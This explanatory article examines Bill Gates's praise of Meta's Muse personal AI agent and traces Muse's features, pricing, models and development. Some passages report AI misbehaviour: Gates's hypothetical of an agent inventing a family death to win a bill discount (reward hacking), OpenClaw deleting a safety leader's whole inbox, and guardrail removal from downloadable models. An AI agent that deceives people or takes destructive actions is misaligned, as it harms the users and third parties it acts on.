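# Bill Gates's claim that Meta's Muse is the first truly great consumer AI product

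## Muse and the idea of a personal AI agent

Muse is a personal AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for one person over time, using that person's accounts and data. Meta released it in the United States on 8 September 2026 and later in Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union. In an October 2026 interview Bill Gates called Muse "the first truly great consumer AI product" and praised Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI.

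Gates co-founded Microsoft and left its board in 2020. He now focuses publicly on philanthropy and also warns that society is not ready for AI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August. Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook and is Meta's chief executive. Wang, who is 29, co-founded the data company Scale AI and became Meta's chief AI officer after a phone call with Zuckerberg. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) treats that call as the origin of Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), the division that builds both Muse and the AI models it runs on.

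### One restaurant booking, two kinds of program

Suppose someone types a request for a table for four on Friday evening, at a place where a vegan can eat.

A chatbot is a program that answers messages but does not act on the user's accounts by itself or do anything between messages. It passes each request to a language model, which is software that produces text from patterns learned from large amounts of writing, and it may also search the web. If a user asks where to eat on Friday, the chatbot might list five restaurants with a line about each menu. The user then has to open the booking site, ask the chatbot for alternatives if the first choice is full, check whether Friday clashes with anything, enter a name and phone number, and copy the booking into a calendar.

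A personal AI agent starts from the same sentence but has more to work with. Through connectors, which let it read or act in other services, it can check the user's calendar to see whether Friday is free. Meta's launch post, *Introducing Muse*, lists functions that cover most of the remaining steps. Muse stores details from earlier conversations, so it may already have a record of which friend is vegan. It can open its own browser and fill out the booking form. If the restaurant wants a deposit, Muse should ask the user first, because Meta designed it to seek approval before making a purchase or sending an email. Once the user agrees, it can pay through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe, which generates a one-time card number so that the restaurant doesn't see the real one. If the restaurant is full, Muse can keep working on the task after the user closes the app and send a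 message when something changes.

*Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a computer on Meta's servers that connects to a person's email, calendar or health information and can control them on command. The computer is a virtual machine, which exists only in software, and Meta keeps it separate from other users' machines.

The booking above is how the process is meant to go, pieced together from Meta's own description. Real bookings can go wrong in more ways. An agent that picks the wrong Friday has made a commitment in somebody's name, possibly with money attached, which is more serious than a chatbot suggesting a bad restaurant. The restaurant's side may also not want agents making bookings. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that the booking service Resy has made clear it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

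An agent that asks its user to approve every click saves hardly any time. Meta executives told Axios that it is also less safe, because people who face a stream of small requests begin to approve them by reflex. Meta has Muse ask for approval before sensitive actions and proceed with low-risk ones that the user has already authorised. The product's quality depends largely on whether Meta draws that line in the right place.

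The distinction between chatbot and agent is more useful for classifying behaviour than brands. A chatbot with a browser and access to a user's email acts as an agent while it uses them. For Meta, though, the distinction is the selling point, as Constantin (2026) observed in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, the day after the launch. In the interview behind Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*, Zuckerberg described a broader ambition to give everyone in the world "a very capable personal agent that can understand their goals" and work on them around the clock.

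### Where Muse is available and what it costs

Muse looks like a text thread. Users can name their agent, give it an avatar and choose how it talks. At launch it ran on iPhones, Android phones and the web at muse.ai, and people could also message it in WhatsApp. Meta offers it only to adults. The company planned to add support for its AI glasses later. In a September demonstration, Zuckerberg asked his glasses aloud to book a meeting with a colleague.

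Muse was first released only in the United States. Canada followed within two months, as *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026) gave a combined user total for the two countries by 9 November. Muse reached the United Kingdom on 24 November, on the same phones, the web and WhatsApp, with support for local retailers and travel services (Levytam, 2026, *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK*). Clifton (2026), in *Meta’s AI agent Muse launches in the UK*, described it as the first AI agent product from a Big Tech company in that country and expected regulators to watch it carefully. The European Union release came next, on 7 December. Meta's announcement, *Meet Muse* (2026), suggests using Muse to book a ski weekend in the French Alps.

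Meta's launch post describes Muse as "free for most of what people need" and mentions subscriptions for heavier use, but doesn't give prices. On the day of the US launch, Axios reported plans at $20 and $100 a month. Zuckerberg set the free tier's limit at 100 million tokens per week in a launch-day post quoted in eesel AI's *Meta Muse pricing*.

A token is the unit in which language models process text, and on average it is roughly three-quarters of an English word. A hundred million tokens is about 75 million words, or several hundred novels. That would be nearly inexhaustible for a chatbot, but an agent uses tokens much faster because the model has to read the web pages and emails it opens, then reread much of the accumulated record at each new step. Even so, Wang told Axios that the vast majority of users should be able to do what they need within the free tier, and that the subscriptions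 help cover computing costs for the heaviest users.

Muse carries no advertising, which is unusual for Meta. Advertising brings in more than 98% of the company's $201 billion in annual revenue, according to *What Muse Wonder and frontier AI means for Meta* (Nusca, 2026). Wang said that Meta was looking at commerce as another source of income. For now, Meta bears the high cost of serving users who never subscribe, so Muse's user numbers may include many people who would not pay for it.

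### Several things called Muse

Meta has given the same first name to an app, several AI models and a gadget. Muse with no second word is the app.

At launch, the app ran on Muse Spark, a family of language models that Meta had released five months earlier, in April 2026. It was the first model from MSL, and Meta kept it closed, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, so outsiders cannot download it and run it themselves. They can download Muse Glimmer, which followed in August. On 12 October Meta added Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Nusca describes as bigger, smarter and slower than Muse Spark. Meta intends them to power some of what the app does.

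The app and the models are easy to confuse. Reviewers who tried the app in September were using it on Muse Spark. The benchmark scores that Meta published with Muse Wonder in October measure a model. A frustrating app can run on a strong model, so neither kind of evidence can replace the other.

Zuckerberg showed a hardware device called the Muse Charm at Connect, Meta's annual conference, on 23 September. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls it a palm-sized keychain device for talking to Muse. Newsroom America's *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026) likens it to a smartwatch without a strap, with a screen that shows the user's agent as an animated character. Meta promised it would be on sale by December but did not name a price. Microsoft's Muse, a 2025 model that generates video-game scenes, is unrelated to Meta's.

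### From the 2025 memo to December 2026

The idea behind Muse is older than the app. In the summer of 2025, Zuckerberg wrote a memo on "personal superintelligence", his term for very powerful AI that works for an individual's goals. Wang helped write it. In an interview published in Chinese by Huxiu, *Alexandr Wang揭秘Muse诞生内幕* (2026), he recalled that many of the memo's ideas were an early sketch of what Muse became.

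Accounts differ on how directly the memo led to Muse. Sources reported that Zuckerberg already had something like Muse in mind. According to ifeng's *汪滔交底* (2026), which draws on Wang's recollections, Meta had a direction but no clear product until early 2026, when Wang and his colleague Nat Friedman began experimenting with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Both accounts can be true if the memo described the product's purpose and its form came from OpenClaw, which seems the most likely reading.

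- **Summer 2025:** Zuckerberg publishes the memo, and Meta sets up MSL under Wang.
- **February 2026:** Wang and Friedman write internal memos in favour of a personal agent. Their team builds a prototype in one or two weeks.
- **April 2026:** Meta releases Muse Spark.
- **August 2026:** Zuckerberg publishes a long essay that promises a personal AI agent for everyone. The podcast This Week in Startups discusses it on the day that Meta releases Muse Glimmer.
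- **8 September 2026:** Muse launches in the United States.
- **18 September 2026:** Muse becomes the top app in Apple's US App Store.
- **23 September 2026:** Zuckerberg presents the Muse Charm and calls Muse the centrepiece of Meta's vision.
- **12 October 2026:** Meta announces Muse Wonder.
- **October 2026:** Gates makes his remark about Muse.
- **By 9 November 2026:** Muse has users in Canada.
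- **24 November 2026:** Muse launches in the United Kingdom.
- **7 December 2026:** Meta announces the release in the European Union.

When Gates made the claim, Muse was at most eight weeks old and not yet officially available outside North America.

### Three questions in one phrase

Gates's phrase is short, and it runs together three questions that need different evidence.

One question is whether Muse is popular. Gates did not say so explicitly, but the word "consumer" suggests it, since it would be odd to call a consumer product great if consumers tried it once and left. Downloads and chart positions are the easiest evidence to find, but also the easiest to read too much into. Parekh, who called Muse the surprise consumer AI hit of September, warned in the same piece that downloads are not the same as usage or revenue. Better evidence would show how many people come back after the first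 week and how many pay.

Millions of people may install Muse because it is free and comes from a company whose other apps are already on their phones, so wide adoption would be weak evidence that it does its job well, such as booking the right table. A good agent has to be reliable and safe as well as charming, because the user has given it access to an inbox and perhaps a bank account. A product that is delightful on most days could still fail this test because of a few bad ones.

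Meta and Gates both called Muse a first, but they made different claims. Meta headed its launch post with a claim to "The World's First Personal AI Agent Built for Everyone", which depends mostly on the words "Built for Everyone", because agents existed before Muse. OpenClaw was one, and the writer at Sources, who liked Muse, described Muse as "essentially OpenClaw for normies". Gates called Muse the first truly great consumer AI product, and OpenClaw's earlier release does little to weaken that claim if OpenClaw was never really a product for ordinary consumers. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, is a stronger challenge to it. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT long before Muse appeared, so anyone who agrees with Gates has to hold that it was not truly great despite its wide use.

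## What Bill Gates said and how much weight it bears

Gates's verdict on Muse is seven words long, and its source is unconfirmed. The exact wording, the programme on which he spoke and the question he was answering are all uncertain. His praise of Wang is even harder to assess because none of its wording is confirmed. The reported remark includes no reasons for either opinion and no reservations, though Gates may have given some.

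The most likely setting for the claim is *Decoder*, an interview podcast from the technology site The Verge, which ran a 71-minute conversation with Gates on 22 October 2026. Huxiu published a Chinese version the next day. Its summary and highlights cover danger, regulation and jobs, and don't mention Muse or Wang. This is only weak evidence against *Decoder* as the source, because the Chinese version is a selection of about 9,000 characters, and an editor choosing passages about catastrophe could easily have left out praise for an app.

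How much the remark means depends on context that is missing. If an interviewer had asked Gates to name a consumer AI product he admired, the seven words might be just a quick answer to a friendly question. They would be more striking if he had brought up Muse himself during a conversation about bioterrorism. He could also have gone on to complain about its mistakes. The phrase is best treated as a reported opinion, with no supporting evidence that a reader can check.

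His views on Wang, on agents and on AI in general are much better documented.

### Earlier praise of Wang

Gates had singled out Wang before Muse existed. Patrick Collison, the chief executive of Stripe, interviewed Gates about his memoir, *Source Code*, at the Computer History Museum in California on 11 February 2025, the date given in The Singju Post's transcript. Asked which founders in their 20s were at the top of the technology industry, Gates named only Wang, then 28 and running Scale AI. Benzinga quotes the answer: "I think Alex Wang, who does AI data, he’s still in his 20s."

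Gates thought well of Wang before Wang had any connection with Meta or its agent, Muse. Meta hired Wang in June 2025, when it also paid $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in his company, according to Fortune (2026).

Still, the compliment was limited. The question was partly about age, and Gates was recognising Wang's standing in the industry. Scale AI sold data to companies that build AI models, including OpenAI and Microsoft, which is very different from designing an app for the public. The 2025 answer makes it more believable that Gates praised Wang in October 2026, but it is not independent evidence that Muse is good. It may even suggest that Gates was inclined to like whatever Wang did next.

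### What Gates expected of agents in 2023

Gates has used superlatives about AI before. In his March 2023 essay *The Age of AI has begun*, he called the GPT class of language models "the most important advance in technology since the graphical user interface", a line Willison quoted under the same title. A graphical user interface lets people use windows, icons and menus instead of typing commands. According to PC Gamer, Gates wrote that only two technology demonstrations in his life had struck him as revolutionary. The first was a graphical user interface in 1980, and the second was an OpenAI model answering questions from an advanced school biology exam in 2022.

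Gates was praising a technology in that essay, while his remark about Muse concerns a product. The two opinions are compatible, because someone can find a technology revolutionary and still wait years for a good product built on it. But he ranks things so readily that his rankings probably deserve a little less weight.

Two months later, at an AI event in San Francisco in May 2023, Gates said that whoever won the race to build a personal agent would have the big prize, because people would stop visiting search sites, productivity sites and Amazon. The agent would understand its owner's needs and habits and read what the owner had no time for. He thought a start-up was about as likely to win as a tech giant, and said he would be disappointed if Microsoft did not compete.

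He gave a fuller description that November in an essay on his website, *AI is about to completely change how you use computers*. Fortune's *Bill Gates predicts everyone will have an AI-powered personal assistant* (2023) covered the forecast, which he expected to come true within five years. In an example about planning a holiday, he contrasted a travel bot that finds hotels within a budget with an agent that could use its owner's travel dates and preference for new places or old favourites to suggest destinations and book suitable restaurants.

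The table compares the main parts of the two forecasts with what Muse offered by early December 2026.

| Gates's forecast in 2023 | Muse by December 2026 | Fulfilled? |
|---|---|---|
| People say what they want in ordinary language instead of choosing an app for each task | Users write to Muse in a text thread, and it opens a browser or uses connectors | Largely, where other services allow agents |
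| The agent works across services and understands all of a person's activities | Muse can reach email, calendar, health, shopping, payment and smart-home services | Partly, since it can use only what the user connects |
| The agent acts before its owner asks | Muse works on a goal in the background and returns when something changes | Partly, since the user normally supplies the goal |
| The owner makes the final decisions | Muse is meant to ask before it sends an email or makes a purchase | Yes, by design |
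| Agents replace search, shopping and productivity sites | Muse uses many of those sites on a person's behalf | No |
| Everyone has an agent within five years | Adults in the US, Canada, the UK and the EU can use Muse | Not yet, with the deadline in November 2028 |

The list of services in the second row comes from NDTV (2026), which adds that users choose which services to connect and can revoke access. Meta's examples are similar in spirit to Gates's essay, such as getting a better price for a car, lowering a bill, or changing a training plan when other parts of someone's life change.

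This resemblance may explain the praise. Muse arrived 34 months into Gates's five-year forecast and did, at least on paper, much of what he had described, so he might naturally see it as the product he had been expecting. That is also a reason for caution, because an early success for agents makes him look good as a forecaster. The comparison also doesn't show how well Muse performs the functions described in the essay.

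Some of what Gates hoped for is much further off. He imagined health care agents that would help patients decide whether they needed treatment, and he expected personal tutoring to become widely available. Muse can connect to health data and offer a flexible training plan, but that is a modest step towards helping a sick person decide whether to see a doctor.

His ideas about the market were less settled. In May 2023 he talked about a winner, but by November he thought no single company would dominate. He expected that people would pay for most agents and that advertising would support some of the free ones. So far Meta doesn't charge most Muse users or show them advertising. That may change, and advertising would raise a problem Gates had already noticed. He wanted customers to pay so that companies would have a reason to make agents serve their owners instead of advertisers.

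### His warnings in 2026

Over the same three years Gates became much more worried about AI. McKay (2026), in *Bill Gates Suggests He's the Man to Convince Donald Trump*, says he went from promoting the technology to emphasising the harm it could do. On 26 August 2026, 13 days before Muse's American launch, Gates published an essay of nearly 6,000 words that called for new taxes and bans. He wanted the risks to be treated as "the world’s top priority", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

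Gates told Axios that the good effects of AI were coming slowly while most of the bad ones were imminent. He said that on its present course the technology had "a very high chance of a net negative outcome", which is a stronger claim than a warning that something might go wrong.

Gates's most urgent fears concern biology and computer security. He now puts the risk of bioterrorism at about 50 times that of a natural pandemic, according to Tech Brew. In September, he told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein that AI had crossed danger thresholds in both fields early in 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *'The most dangerous thing'*). On *Decoder*, he argued that only a few large states used to be able to cause destruction on this scale, but AI is spreading the ability to small groups, some of which would attack for money and others simply to do damage.

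On *Meet the Press* on 27 September, Gates said that AI could drive events that cause a billion deaths if nobody acts. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *'A billion deaths'* that Gates thinks neither an emergency kill switch nor self-regulation would be enough. He called AI "the most dangerous thing humans have ever gone near". Klein was struck by how afraid Gates seemed, according to the episode description for The Ezra Klein Show's *Bill Gates’s Blunt Warning on A.I* (2026).

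Gates is also concerned about work. On *Decoder* he predicted about 20 turbulent years in which AI makes white-collar skills less scarce and humanoid robots make physical labour cheap. He thought abundance might follow, but that society had not prepared for the transition. His proposals include reserving certain jobs, such as childcare, for people and taxing AI tokens so that companies gain less from automation. A token tax might also apply to Muse's free tier, depending on how lawmakers wrote it.

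Gates has also changed his mind about how soon people could lose control of AI. In August he told GeekWire that he was no longer convinced the problem was many years away. On *Decoder* he attributed part of the problem to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring the results of what it tries. People who set a goal leave many rules unstated because other people already know them, but a model may break any rule that the score leaves out if doing so raises the score.

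The argument applies to AI agents. Suppose a user asks an agent to lower a phone bill. A human helper would understand not to invent a death in the family to win the company's sympathy, but an agent rewarded in training only for the size of the discount might learn to do so. The agent's maker can train against this behavior, but only if it foresees the problem or catches it in testing.

Gates wants governments to impose safety rules, as they do for cars and aircraft. He told Klein that leaving the industry to regulate itself was "insane". By 11 October he was seeking a meeting with President Trump, according to TMZ's *Bill Gates Warns A.I. Is Most Dangerous Technology Ever, Wants Trump Meeting* (2026). He said on *Decoder* that he would support a worldwide slowdown if countries could verify it, but that he had seen no workable proposal.

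### How he can praise Muse and fear AI

A person can like a product and fear the technology behind it, just as many people enjoy driving and support speed limits. Gates has himself compared AI with cars, but he told *Decoder* that cars pose less than a millionth of the danger. He also said there that he was not a doomer, someone who regards catastrophe as more or less inevitable. In his August essay he wrote that AI could become "the greatest equalizer ever invented" or "the worst source of injustice".

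The hopeful half of that sentence suggests one reason he might like Muse. Wealthy people already have assistants who book their travel and argue with companies for them. A free AI agent that did this well would give many others some of the same help. Gates has made AI's effect on equality a priority for his foundation, which plans to spend around $200 billion over two decades. This explanation of his remark is a guess, but it is consistent with what he has said elsewhere.

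Gates came closest to reconciling the two attitudes in the *Decoder* interview, when he discussed guardrails, the restrictions that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. In Huxiu's version, he says the near-term risk is relatively manageable if a company keeps its guardrails in place and puts serious effort into monitoring how people use the model, and that the gravest near-term danger comes from models whose guardrails someone has removed.

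This distinction applies within Meta's Muse line. Meta runs Muse on its own servers and keeps Muse Spark closed, so it can watch for abuse and change the restrictions. It has much less control over Muse Glimmer, because people can download the model, run it on their own computers and try to remove its guardrails. Someone who shares Gates's fears could admire the Muse app and object to Glimmer being downloadable without contradicting themselves.

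Gates also favours controlling AI with a layer of fixed rules, written as ordinary software outside the model, that every action must pass through. One of his examples is a rule that forbids the system from emailing strangers without authorisation. Such a rule does not depend on the model's judgement, so it would still apply if the model were confused or deceptive. Muse's requests for approval before it sends an email have a similar purpose, but they satisfy Gates's idea only to the extent that separate software enforces them and the model cannot skip them. Gates admits that nobody yet knows how to contain a very clever AI this way.

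He thought the outer layer was the most promising approach. He also mentioned two others, which were finding a replacement for reinforcement learning and learning to read what happens inside a model.

The guardrail argument applies to hackers and terrorists but much less to the other harms Gates lists, some of which a successful consumer agent could make worse. If Muse can negotiate a bill or plan a trip as well as a person can, people who do that work for a living will face new competition. Gates also worries that children and adults may form deep emotional connections with AI. On *Decoder*, he agreed with Mustafa Suleyman, an AI executive at Microsoft, that the document Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models encourages AI to behave too much like a person. Users can give Muse a name and avatar, which raises a related concern, although Meta restricts the app to adults.

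Gates's distinction between guarded and unguarded models explains why he could regard Muse as safe enough to admire in the short run, but not why a very good agent used by hundreds of millions of people would be good for them or for the labour market.

### Gates as a judge of Muse

Few people have more experience than Gates with software that reaches the general public. He ran Microsoft while Windows and Office spread to homes and workplaces around the world. Next Big Idea Club's *Bill Gates Says Superhuman AI May Be Closer Than You Think* credits him with predicting in 1980 that there would one day be a computer on every desk. He knows how hard it is to turn an impressive demonstration into something that people without technical training can use every day, which is much of what Meta set out to do with an agent modelled on OpenClaw.

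His record with consumer products is mixed, however, especially with assistants. In 1995 Microsoft released Bob, a program that used cartoon guides to make computers friendlier, and dropped it about a year later. Microsoft followed it with Clippy, an animated paperclip that interrupted people working in Office and was widely mocked. Gates has called losing the smartphone market to Google's Android his greatest mistake. These failures may have taught him what a bad assistant looks like, but they also show that he can misjudge what consumers want.

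Whether Gates has used Muse is unclear. He described how he uses AI in *Bill Gates in his own words* (Bishop and Cook, 2026), a GeekWire podcast episode of interview highlights. The episode came out on 29 August, ten days before the launch, so it cannot show whether he tried Muse later. If he connected his email and calendar and relied on Muse for several weeks, his opinion rests on something like a product test, but if he only saw a demonstration or heard about it from friends, he was judging an idea and a presentation.

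Gates's financial interests could bias him either for or against Muse. He made his fortune at Microsoft, which sells its own AI assistant, Copilot, and made its partnership with OpenAI one of its top priorities, as McKay notes. By calling Muse the first truly great consumer AI product, he passed over both Copilot and ChatGPT. Praise for a competitor is usually more believable than praise for a partner, because the speaker has less to gain.

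But Gates also has business ties to Meta. In January 2026, Meta agreed to help fund two reactors from TerraPower, the nuclear company Gates founded, and secured rights to energy from up to six more. TerraPower benefits if Meta does well and needs more electricity. Nothing suggests that the deal led him to praise Muse, and a seven-word remark in an interview would be an unlikely way to protect the deal. Still, it would be misleading to present him as having commercial ties only to Meta's rival.

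Personal ties are harder to measure. Gates told GeekWire that the AI company leaders he knows, "which is basically everybody but Elon", are all worried about the technology. He and Zuckerberg have known each other for years, and in 2010 Zuckerberg signed the Giving Pledge, which Gates helped create and whose signers promise to give away most of their wealth. People tend to be generous about the work of friends. But Gates was plainly willing to annoy people he knows. He spent the autumn of 2026 criticising the industry in public, and complained to GeekWire that companies silence worried employees because they fear bad publicity while raising money.

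There is little reason to think Gates was insincere, but he could still be wrong, and his opinion is better evidence for some parts of the claim than for others. It carries the most weight on quality, because his experience helps him recognise when a product has made a difficult technology easy to use. He has no special knowledge of how many people use Muse or keep using it, and Meta's figures are better evidence on that. Whether Muse was first depends on which earlier products he considered and why he thought they fell short of greatness, which he is not known to have explained.

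Reliability is harder to judge, even for an expert who uses the product every day. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one task out of every 50, and the mistakes are independent, it has about a 67% chance (0.98^20) of completing 20 tasks without one. About two out of three people who gave it 20 tasks would therefore see nothing wrong, and might reasonably call it great. If a million people each gave it 20 tasks, it would make about 400,000 serious mistakes.

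## How Muse was built, in its makers' accounts

Most of what outsiders know about the making of Muse comes from three Meta executives. Wang described it to the podcaster David Senra in October 2026, in the interview that Huxiu published in Chinese. He and Zuckerberg added details in a conversation with John Collison, a co-founder of Stripe, in Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026). Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had explained in July what went wrong before Wang arrived.

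The two October interviews came out within a day of each other, as Meta was announcing a new model. They are partly promotion, which Wang openly enjoys. He posted jokes about Muse on X so obsessively that he struggled to concentrate in meetings, according to 字母榜's *汪滔交底：Muse是玩龙虾玩出来的* (2026). He wanted people to notice the app and to think Meta was cool again. Still, the people who built Muse know things about it that nobody else does, and outsiders can check some of their claims.

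### Llama 4 and the Scale AI deal

Before Muse, Meta's reputation in AI rested on Llama, a family of language models that outsiders could download. Llama 4 came out in April 2025 to a lukewarm reception. According to *Life After Llama*, critics also alleged that its training data contained answers to benchmark tests, which would have inflated its scores.

Bosworth told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, that a healthy lab has some people improving its current model while others explore new approaches for later ones. By his account, Meta had put all its future ideas into Llama 3, so it had nothing new ready for Llama 4. It fell behind on reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, and on mixture of experts, a design that saves computing by using only part of the model at a time. Bosworth admitted that Meta had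 not been focused enough. His explanation is candid but also rather forgiving, since it attributes the shortage of ideas to how good the previous model was.

Zuckerberg began asking Wang for advice that month. Two days after their first call, Wang sent a long memo about what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. According to Witman, its first principle was that a few exceptional people matter more than a large staff, and its second was to be willing to start over.

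The advice soon turned into a negotiation, and the two sides reached a deal five or six weeks after the first call. Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which valued the company at about $29 billion but gave Meta no control of it. *Meet Alexandr Wang, the 28-Year-Old Who Went from MIT Dropout to Billionaire* (Shibu, 2025) reported that Wang's move to a leadership role at Meta was a term of the investment. Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026) describes him as Zuckerberg's "rescue plan".

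Wang was an unusual choice. He had started Scale at 19 and run it for nine years, but had never led a lab that built frontier models.

### A new lab and a very large bet

Zuckerberg recruited for the lab himself and delivered soup to candidates. The recruits included Nat Friedman, who had run GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and Daniel Gross, who had led the start-up Safe Superintelligence. Other researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Apple. Fortune reported rumours of pay packages above $100 million. Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's foundation models team, was reportedly getting $200 million over four years.

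Wang set up the research group with almost no management layers. More than 200 people report to him directly, and they work in small groups whose technical leads make the research decisions. He compares Scale's data business to building skyscrapers, where improvements of 1% or 2% add up, and frontier research to digging for diamonds, where 99 ideas in 100 may fail and the one that works makes up for the rest. He sees himself as a coach who picks the direction, finds the people and gets them what they need. If that is accurate, much of his contribution to Muse is invisible to the app's users.

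Zuckerberg recalled that at the end of 2025, before he and Wang had seen the new models, they were discussing spending $100 billion or $200 billion. That figure was offhand, but Meta expects capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, took Wang aside several times at an executive gathering in Hawaii to warn him that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

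None of these totals is the cost of Muse, because capital spending pays for data centres that serve the whole company, including its advertising business. Meta also committed the money before Wang and Friedman had settled on a personal agent, and before the lab had released a model. When Muse Spark appeared, Meta called it "a ground-up overhaul of our AI efforts", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

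### From OpenClaw to a prototype

Friedman was probably the first person in the lab to use OpenClaw. He told it he wanted to drink more water, and it watched him through a camera at home and praised him when he did. He then gave Wang a prompt that had the agent draw on its owner's emails and photos and ask him round after round of questions about himself. Wang compared the result to three years of therapy in a single conversation. For several weeks, the two men spent nearly all their free time with their agents.

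In February, Wang and Friedman both wrote to Meta's board. Wang argued that a very capable agent might be the final form of the consumer product. Friedman wrote two memos, "The Claw's the Law" and "Trust Is a Must". Their lab had reason to worry about trust, because OpenClaw had deleted the entire inbox of Summer Yue, a safety leader there, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Reportedly Building OpenClaw-Like Agent Called ‘Hatch’*.

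The team built a prototype in a week or two and showed it to the board. It already included the app's cartoon mascot, JollyBot, and an early version of the Muse Charm.

Meta built a personal agent at a time when, Wang recalled, most of the industry saw coding agents as the only product worth competing over. Anthropic's Claude was far ahead in programming, and Wang thought Meta had a better chance with an agent for people's personal lives, since about 3.5 billion people use its apps every day.

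Outside evidence supports the main points of this story. According to The New Claw Times, Zuckerberg said on an earnings call in April, more than four months before the launch, that Meta was building personal agents, and he described OpenClaw's set-up as "pretty rough". The Information also reported before the launch that Meta was working on a consumer version of OpenClaw, then named Hatch.

Friedman acknowledged OpenClaw's influence in September, after users noticed that some of Muse's files had the same names as OpenClaw's. ClawBeat's *Meta admits Muse's likeness to OpenClaw isn't a coincidence* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that he called Muse "heavily inspired" by OpenClaw but built from scratch. One of the shared files, SOUL.md, sets out an agent's personality, values and limits. Friedman said that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had got such things exactly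 right.

### Seven months on reliability

Wang says the prototype was occasionally delightful, but most of the time it worked badly, and it often broke. He thinks excitement over OpenClaw faded because of the same unreliability. Bosworth had a similar experience with an agent he built for himself and his wife in a WhatsApp chat. She never used it herself. Instead, she asked Bosworth for things, and he passed her requests to the agent.

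To close the gap, the team drew up a table of more than a hundred specific behaviours and abilities that a good personal agent needs. The work then ran in a loop:

1. Write a test for each ability, with a minimum score for launch and a higher score that counts as good.
2. Run the tests on a checkpoint, which is a saved version of a model during its training.
3. Find the weakest rows in the table and work out how to train the model to do better on them.
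4. Test the next checkpoint and repeat.

Many checkpoints met the minimum on about 80 abilities but missed it on about 20, which Wang's team judged insufficient. The first checkpoint to pass every test was a specially trained version of Muse Spark 1.3.

Every row matters because a single errand can depend on several abilities at once. If booking a restaurant takes five abilities that each work 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, the booking succeeds only about 77% of the time (0.95^5). Improving each ability to 99% raises that to about 95%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a model that handles most things well can still make a frustrating agent.

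The team also watched new users download and try Muse. In A/B tests, which compare results from people given different versions, the team found that the experience was extremely sensitive to the quality of the model. Users needed Muse to finish tasks consistently, explain itself clearly and ask when it needed guidance.

This is the most informative part of Wang's account and the hardest to check. Meta chose the abilities, wrote the tests and set the pass marks, and Wang described them only in outline. A perfect score therefore shows that Meta met its own standard, but not how high that standard was. A team that trains a model against a fixed list may also improve its scores faster than its performance on the errands people bring. Testing with new users reduces that risk, but the finished app's performance with strangers is a better check.

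### What it means for the model to be the product

Wang and Zuckerberg discussed with Collison the idea that "the model is the product". In practice, this means that Muse's model makes, as it goes along, many of the decisions that programmers make in advance for an ordinary app. If Muse books a table for nine o'clock when the user asked for seven, and doesn't point out the change, Meta has to fix the model's behavior rather than the interface, often by training the model further.

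Zuckerberg said that Meta trains its models end to end to be good personal agents, which affects what the lab works on. Wang's team put particular effort into the models' ability to understand images and video, because Meta expected people to need it more in their private lives than in office work.

Zuckerberg's favourite test is mixed martial arts. Cameras in his gym record him fighting, and Muse has to give him advice during the one-minute break between rounds. It writes software to pull still frames from the video, then comments on things like his balance and hip position. When it took 30 seconds to reply, he told it to make itself faster. He had done the same thing with OpenClaw before Muse worked. Wang said in the interview that he had not known Zuckerberg treated this as a test of the product.

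In Bosworth's view, the value comes from combining a model with a product, a way of reaching people and a good consumer experience. "The model itself isn't the value," he told Kantrowitz, predicting that consumers would soon stop caring which model they were using. He said Meta also rents models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that owning a competitive one mainly gives it independence and bargaining power.

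The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since a user may not care which model runs an agent and still notice immediately when a worse one misses an appointment. But they suggest different explanations for Muse's success. If Bosworth is right, a rival with a comparable model could still struggle to match the app, whereas if the training matters most, a rival could catch up by training its own model for the same errands.

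### Why Meta waited until September

Wang's account of the seven months mainly concerns reliability, while Zuckerberg has stressed safety. A week after the launch, he said Meta had delayed Muse for months, as Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) reported. Vu Tran, a member of the Muse team, wrote that he had wanted to release the app early and improve it afterwards, but that Zuckerberg insisted on addressing privacy and security first. According to 字母榜, Muse had been more or less finished in May.

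That date is hard to reconcile with Wang's table. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 to the public on 9 July, so the version of 1.3 that passed every test probably came later. Perhaps the app was ready in May but the model wasn't. In that case, some of the delay that Meta attributes to caution was also time it needed to make Muse work.

The New York Times published a less flattering account on 9 October, citing three people familiar with the matter. In August, an agent from a 14-person start-up called Instinct had suddenly become popular. Worried about losing the lead, Zuckerberg called in Wang and Friedman and decided Muse could launch despite remaining risks. Jornal 24 Horas' *Zuckerberg ignorou riscos de segurança para acelerar lançamento do Muse, diz jornal* (2026) also relays Meta's response. A spokesperson denied that pressure from Instinct had changed the plans and said the delays had helped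 Meta get everything right.

Both sides agree that safety concerns delayed Muse for months, but they disagree about whether Meta had resolved those concerns by September. The executives' interviews cannot settle that. Zuckerberg had a reason to emphasise the delay, because in the same remarks he was arguing that AI companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe and don't need a coordinated slowdown. Anonymous sources may have their own motives. Wang's conversation with Senra is little help because they recorded it on 5 October, four days before the Times report appeared.

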